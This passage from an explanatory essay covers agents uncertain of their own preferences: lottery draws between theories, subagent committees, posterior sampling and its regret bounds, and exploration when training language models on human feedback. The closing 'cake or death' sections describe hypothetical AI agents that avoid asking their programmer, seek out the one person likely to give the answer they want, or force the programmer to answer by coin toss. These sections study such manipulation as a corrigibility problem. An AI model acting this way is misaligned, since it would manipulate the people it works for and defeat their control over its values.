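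Drawing repeatedly favours theories that permit interfering with later draws. Suppose one theory, with 10% of the agent's confidence, tells the agent to rig the lottery permanently in that theory's favour, while the other theories forbid this as cheating. With a draw every day, the chance that the agent will have rigged the lottery within 30 days is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The agent could prevent this by limiting what each day's theory may decide, but it would have to choose those limits without relying on the theory drawn that day.

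### After a lasting draw

A single lasting draw avoids most of these problems because it leaves the agent with a fixed utility function. Suppose the agent in the running example draws P2. It then always chooses B over C and C over A. Its choices meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, nobody can use it as a money pump, and an observer will see no sign that it once considered P1. The 60% and 40% would show up only in a large population of such agents, as the shares that chose A and B.

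But the agent still has 60% confidence in P1. If exactly one candidate is correct, the agent is probably wrong by its own estimate, and it could improve its chances by switching to P1. It therefore needs some way to bind itself to the result of the draw. It also can't use evidence about which candidate is correct unless it reopens the question, which brings back the difficulties of repeated draws.

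A club has a better reason to respect a draw, since the members who lost had a fair chance. But it has little reason to make the draw permanent. One member would then decide everything for as long as the club existed, while separate draws for many small decisions would give each member close to their share of the decisions.

### Committees that sign contracts

An agent with several candidate preferences could also change its situation only when every candidate favors the change, which requires neither drawing nor weighing. *Why Subagents?*, an online essay, defends this as a model of agents without a single utility function. It describes someone who likes both pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza better than plain cheese, but who keeps whichever of the two they already have. This person has incomplete preferences rather than being indifferent, because an indifferent person would be willing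 to swap back and forth.

We can model this person as a committee of two subagents, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms, each with a veto. The committee never trades in a circle, so nobody can exploit it as a money pump. The essay argues that a committee of this kind can represent any non-circular preferences over finitely many options. It also applies the idea to financial markets. A market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, and the traders won't redistribute that wealth on their own, so the market has no single utility function.

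The essay's author later changed position in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with a co-author. It argues that a committee with vetoes can miss improvements that every member wants, and that its members therefore have a reason to sign contracts that turn the committee into a utility maximiser. In its example, John and David share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
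|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David does. They could agree in advance that John will give up the first veto and David the second. Together they would then have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

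This contract may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose the pair start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and receive at most one offer. If they have mushroom, there is a 20% chance that someone offers anchovy. If they have anchovy, there is an 80% chance that someone offers pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, the pizza never changes, and it is worth 2 to David and 1.5 to John on average. If both give up their vetoes, John's average rises to 2.2 but David's falls to 1.8, so David won't sign the contract.

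Randomising solves this. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of only 1/4, which they settle by a draw when they sign. Each kind of trade now happens 10% of the time:

| Final topping | With vetoes | With the randomised contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 50% | 40% |
| Anchovy | 50% | 50% |
| Pepperoni | 0% | 10% |

The contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and in effect shifts some of the chance of mushroom to pepperoni. David's average rises to 2.1 and John's to 1.6.

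Whatever the result of the draw, the pair then act on one ranking. If David has lost his veto, it is the complete ranking above. If he has kept it, the pair still won't trade between anchovy and pepperoni, but both now rank above mushroom, so anchovy and pepperoni can share one utility level. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that this is true in general. As long as some option is unranked against both of two others that are ranked against each other, a further contract can improve things for everyone. Once no such gaps remain, the committee is a utility maximiser.

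This is a single lasting draw, but it differs from the sampling rule. The complete ranking matches neither John's preferences nor David's, since John puts mushroom above anchovy and David puts anchovy above pepperoni. The odds depend on how often each offer arises, not on anyone's confidence. The contract exchanges influence, as in the example of ten points against one, and the draw only makes the exchange even.

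The argument is informal, as the essay acknowledges, and depends on several assumptions. John and David must expect the same offers, or there may be no odds that both of them like. They must also agree on how to share the gain. And they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, where each vetoes any topping he likes less, even if it would lead to a better one. The essay suggests that this could fit a system whose preferences are set in advance by a designer or a process such as evolution.

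An agent that plans ahead while trading may not need the contract. Suppose it has mushroom and knows that it can trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni. It can rule out keeping the mushroom, because both subagents prefer pepperoni, and still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. It takes the anchovy and may then stop or trade for pepperoni, and neither result is worse than mushroom according to both subagents. John would object to stopping at anchovy, so this approach suits a single agent with incomplete preferences better than two people sharing a pizza.

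## Sampling while the preferences are still being learned

The agents so far have learned nothing from the results of their choices. But a cook can see whether the guests finish their food, and a doctor can ask how a patient feels about a treatment. An option may then be worth trying for what the agent can learn from it, even if it is probably not the best. This gives the sampling rule a new advantage.

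Posterior sampling is the sampling rule for an agent that keeps learning. It is also called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933. "Posterior" is the statistician's word for a confidence distribution that takes account of the evidence so far. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one candidate preference, with probability equal to the agent's current confidence in it.
2. Take the option that candidate ranks best.
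3. Observe the result.
4. Update the confidence distribution, and start again.

The update follows Bayes' rule. If Pr(*o* | *P*<sub>i</sub>, *x*) is the chance of seeing result *o* after choosing *x* when *P*<sub>i</sub> is correct, the new confidence in *P*<sub>i</sub> is

$$c_i' = \frac{c_i \Pr(o \mid P_i, x)}{\sum_j c_j \Pr(o \mid P_j, x)}$$

### Pasta or spicy stew

Suppose someone cooks for a new housemate every evening. Pasta is worth 0.5 to the housemate, whatever their tastes. A spicy stew is worth 1 if the housemate loves spice and 0 if not. The cook is 30% confident that the housemate loves spice, and will find out for certain by serving the stew once.

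Under a weighted combination that counts only tonight's dinner, the stew scores 0.3 and the pasta 0.5. The cook serves pasta and learns nothing, so he or she makes the same choice every night.

A cook who samples has a 30% chance of serving the stew each night, so finding out whether the housemate loves it takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3 nights, on average. After that, the cook serves stew every night if the housemate loves it and pasta if they don't, which is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 a night in expectation.

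A cook who plans ahead compares whole sequences of dinners. With *n* nights left, serving the stew tonight is worth 0.3 + 0.65(*n* − 1) in total, and serving pasta every night is worth 0.5*n*. The stew is worth more when *n* > 7/3, so this cook serves it tonight if three or more nights remain.

| Method | First night | Each night in the long run | Total over ten nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh tonight's dinner only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.00 |
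| Sampling | 0.44 | 0.65 | 5.82 |
| Planning ahead | 0.3 | 0.65 | 6.15 |

The cook who plans ahead does best and never draws at random. This cook also uses a weighted combination, but applies it to whole plans. The first cook's mistake was to look only one night ahead. (An agent whose fixed utility function simply values stew at 0.3 would serve pasta for ever, because it would have nothing to learn.)

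Sampling is useful mainly because exact planning is often impossible. With ten dishes and a yes-or-no reaction to each, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of dishes and reactions over ten dinners. Reactions are also less clear in practice. Suppose the housemate praises every dish they love and, out of politeness, 40% of the dishes they hate. One compliment on a spicy dish then raises the cook's confidence that the housemate loves spice from 30% to only 52%.

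Upper confidence bound methods explore efficiently without randomness. They score each option at the highest value the evidence makes plausible, then choose the option with the highest score. A cook using this method would serve the stew on the first night, because it could be worth 1. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, point out that good bounds can be hard to design or compute, while posterior sampling requires only a draw. In their simulations, posterior sampling also did better than several upper confidence bound methods.

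### A regret bound

Regret here is the total value an agent loses compared with one that knew the correct preference from the start. If *f*(*x*) is the true average value of option *x*, *x*\* is the best option and *x*<sub>t</sub> is the agent's choice in round *t*, the Bayesian regret over *T* rounds is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[f(x^*) - f(x_t)\right]$$

where the expectation also averages over which preference is correct, using the agent's initial confidence. Over any number of nights, the sampling cook's regret never exceeds 0.7, and the planning cook's is 0.35. The cook who always serves pasta loses another 0.15 every night.

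Russo and Van Roy prove that with *K* options, posterior sampling satisfies

$$R(T) \le 2\min(K, T) + 4\sqrt{KT\,(2 + 6\log T)}$$

The proof assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that the agent observes a reward after every choice, and that the correct preference doesn't change. The initial confidence distribution can take any form, but if it is inaccurate, the bound on regret grows in proportion to the worst underestimate. For example, the bound doubles for a cook who was 30% confident when 60% would have been accurate.

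The average loss per round shrinks towards zero, though perhaps slowly, even if the total loss keeps growing. With two options, the bound on the total exceeds the number of rounds until about round 1,500, so it guarantees nothing before then. After a million rounds, it limits the average loss to about 0.05.

The proof rests on one property of sampling. Given the evidence so far, the agent's choice has the same probability distribution as the best option. Let *U*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) be the highest plausible value of *x* in round *t*. Its average is then the same for the agent's choice as for the best option, so we can add one and subtract the other:

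$$\mathbb{E}[f(x^*) - f(x_t)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x^*) - U_t(x^*)] + \mathbb{E}[U_t(x_t) - f(x_t)]$$

The first term on the right is hardly ever positive, because an option's true value rarely exceeds its highest plausible value. The second term is large only when the agent is very unsure about the option it has just chosen. But choosing that option produces evidence about it, so the agent can't make the same large mistake many times.

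A similar guarantee holds when each choice is a plan with several steps. The agent then draws one complete hypothesis at the start of each attempt and follows the best plan under it to the end. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for *K* attempts of *H* steps each, with *S* possible situations and *A* actions, regret grows as

$$\sqrt{S A H^3 K}$$

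apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters only when there are few attempts. No method has a slower rate of growth in the worst case. Earlier proofs with comparably sharp bounds required the agent's uncertainties to be largely independent of each other. That would seldom be true of preferences, since learning that someone hates one spicy dish also reveals something about the others.

### When no feedback arrives

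The bound fails if the agent never finds out how well it did. Suppose the housemate eats alone and never comments. The sampling cook's confidence stays at 30%, so dinner is worth 0.44 every night, while pasta would be worth 0.5. Regret grows by 0.21 a night without limit, and sampling does worse than the short-sighted weighting it was supposed to improve on.

This is the usual situation with moral theories. Someone who draws Kantianism and keeps a promise sees what happens next, but receives no reward that shows whether Kantianism is correct. New arguments may change their confidence, but those arguments would be just as available if they had drawn utilitarianism. In the guessing game with coloured cards, the player likewise saw every card whatever the guess, so guessing red taught the player nothing extra.

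Sampling also fails if the agent can learn only by asking and asking lowers utility. Suppose the housemate would answer a question about spice, but asking lowers utility by 0.01. If the cook draws "loves spice", serving the stew is better than asking, and if the cook draws "hates spice", serving pasta is better. The cook never asks, even though the answer would be worth 0.15 a night, because each draw makes the cook act as if the answer were already known.

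An agent that can't get more feedback may have reason to be cautious instead. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training programs on a fixed set of past human comparisons. The method estimates a range of possible rewards for each action and trains the program to do well on the worst part of that range, so the program avoids behaviour that people have rarely compared.

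### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score either one. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) adapts posterior sampling to this kind of feedback. The program makes two independent draws from its beliefs about the user's utilities and about how its environment works. It carries out the best plan under each draw, asks the user which result was better, and updates its beliefs. While the program is unsure, the two plans often differ and the answer is informative. As it becomes confident, both draws tend to produce the same plan and it stops experimenting.

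One answer about a whole sequence of actions doesn't show which action made the difference. The method therefore assumes that a sequence's utility is the sum of the utilities of its steps, and estimates those by regression over all the answers so far. The proof also assumes that the chance of preferring one sequence rises in a straight line with its advantage in utility. With high probability, the regret over *T* steps then grows in the long run as

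$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

The proof uses the information ratio, which is the squared expected loss in a round divided by the information the agent gains about the best plan in that round. If this ratio has an upper limit, the agent can expect to lose a lot only in rounds where it also learns a lot. If the user's answers carried no information, both the ratio and the regret would be unbounded.

Novoseller and colleagues tested the method on three small simulated problems, running each one 100 times with simulated users who sometimes gave the wrong answer. The method clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method and did almost as well as a version of posterior sampling that was given the numerical rewards.

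### Feedback on language models

Companies that train language models on human comparisons have to decide which pairs of responses to show people. They usually take two random responses from the model. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) compared this with three alternatives, including double Thompson sampling. They trained ten small networks to predict which responses people prefer, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 responses. Double Thompson sampling drew one network and took the response it rated highest, then kept drawing networks until one rated a different response highest.

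Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many comparisons to match what the usual practice achieved with 30,000. Another method, which chose the pair whose comparison would be most informative, did well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used comparisons on responses when there was already good reason to think they were poor.

The same group has since dropped the random draw between networks. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a nine-billion-parameter model writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the method picks the pair on which 100 networks disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched standard training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. The result doesn't show whether this way of choosing pairs is better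 than double Thompson sampling, because they didn't include that among their four methods and part of the measured gain came from updating the model continuously during training. In both studies, a larger model simulated the human feedback.

Deliberate exploration may not always be necessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a program can use its current best estimates and still have regret that grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The penalty for straying from the original model stops the probability of any response from falling too far, so the model keeps trying all of them. But the bound contains a factor of e<sup>η</sup>, where η is larger when the penalty is weaker. This factor is about 2.7 when η is 1 and about 22,000 when η is 10. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning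 from Human Feedback*, instead argues for deliberate exploration and adds a bonus for responses whose quality is still uncertain given past data, because a model can otherwise stop trying responses too early when they might be very good.

The most recent of these studies, *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), tests methods that learn about one user at a time. It simulates students who each ask a tutor 24 questions and, for each question, choose between answers in two of six teaching styles. The paper compares its own method, CODuel, with HierTS. Both learn from earlier students what a new one is likely to prefer, but HierTS uses Thompson sampling to choose which styles to show. In the table, a score of 0 means no better than showing random pairs, and 100 means always showing the student's two favourite answers.

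| Method | Eight new student profiles | 350 mixed profiles | 350 profiles with added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| HierTS | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Learning about each student from scratch | 30 | 27 | 28 |

Most of CODuel's advantage over learning from scratch came from its model of how students differ. CODuel also takes into account how a student's answer might help with later questions, but in tests during development this did not significantly improve on showing the two styles that looked best. The comparison with HierTS doesn't isolate the effect of random drawing, because the two methods also model students differently. Still, it suggests that an agent has less need to explore when even its favourite options produce useful feedback, unlike the cook's pasta, which revealed nothing about spice.

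### Treating one's own choice as evidence

A sampling agent will mislead itself if it infers what it wants from what it chooses, as people sometimes do. Suppose the agent in the running example repeatedly chooses between A and B and treats its choices as evidence of its preference, as an observer might treat a person's. It assumes that someone with preference P1 would choose A 80% of the time, and someone with P2 would choose B 80% of the time.

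If the first draw selects A, the agent's confidence in P1 rises from 60% to 86%. That makes A more likely next time, and selecting A again will raise its confidence further. If the agent continues in this way, it will end up almost certain of P1 about 64% of the time and of P2 about 36% of the time, without having learned anything about which is correct.

The mistake is in the assumed probabilities. The agent has a 60% chance of drawing P1 whether or not P1 is correct, so by Bayes' rule the draw should not change its confidence in P1. The agent's reaction to the draw may be evidence, though. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two jobs and feels disappointed by the result has evidence that they prefer the other job.

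The same mistake can distort a weighted combination. Suppose the agent scores each option using the confidence it would have after choosing that option. Choosing A would make it 86% confident in P1, so A scores 86. Choosing B would make it 73% confident in P2, so B scores 73. C, the compromise, scores 80 whatever the agent believes. The agent therefore chooses A over C, although A is worth only 60 on the agent's current evidence.

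### Cake or death

An agent can gain in a similar way by controlling what people tell it. The earlier example of an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths comes from Stuart Armstrong's 2012 LessWrong post *Cake, or death!*. The agent has equal confidence in two utility functions, one that values each cake at 1 and one that values each death at 1. It can first ask its programmer which is right, without losing any utility.

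In the naive version, the agent judges future outcomes by its current average of the two utility functions. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 1.5 on that average. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake a cake, worth 0.5 on the same average, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking therefore has an expected value of only 1, so the agent doesn't ask.

The solution is to judge each possible future by the utility function that would be correct in it. A cake is worth 1 if the programmer says cake, and three deaths are worth 3 if the programmer says death, so asking is worth 2.

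However, a subtler version of the problem remains. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer would say cake, but it is designed to update its confidence only when it hears the answer. Asking will lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still allows three deaths, worth 1.5. The agent again avoids asking because it already knows what the answer would be.

The post's remedy is "conservation of expected correctness". If *p*(*u*) is the agent's confidence that utility function *u* is correct, then for every action *a*,

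$$\mathbb{E}[\,p(u) \mid a\,] = p(u)$$

No action can then predictably raise or lower the agent's confidence. Armstrong's follow-up, *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, requires the expected confidence to be the same for every action, including doing nothing. Once the agent knows a human would say cake, it must value cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

An agent can also steer the answer by choosing whom to ask. In *cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, there are 100 people named Harry, who would all say cake, and one named Gertrude, who would say death. Causing deaths is easier than baking cakes, so an agent that adopts whatever answer it hears should look for Gertrude. An agent that meets the condition gains nothing by looking for her, because it knows in advance what she will say.

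*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) attributes this kind of manipulation to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. One way to make an agent indifferent is compensation. In the naive version, a bonus of 0.5 for asking would make asking and not asking equally good, but an agent that is only indifferent has no reason to ask.

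Conserving expected correctness isn't enough to stop the agent from manipulating the programmer's answer. Suppose the agent can force the programmer to choose an answer by coin toss, and then treats that answer as correct. Its confidence is equally likely to move either way, so expected correctness is conserved. The agent expects a utility of 2 from this and 1.5 from acting without an answer, so it forces the toss, although the result has nothing to do with what the programmer wants.

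To rule this out, the agent must treat the correct preference as a fact that its actions can't change, and use answers only as evidence about that fact. A forced coin toss is then no more informative than the agent's own draws. An agent that does this and maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information, as with the maximal-lottery robot.

This is harder to apply when the agent's actions change what people want. If the cook serves spicy stew every night for a month, the housemate may come to love it. The cook has to decide whether the housemate's present or later tastes should count, and can't learn the answer by serving the stew.
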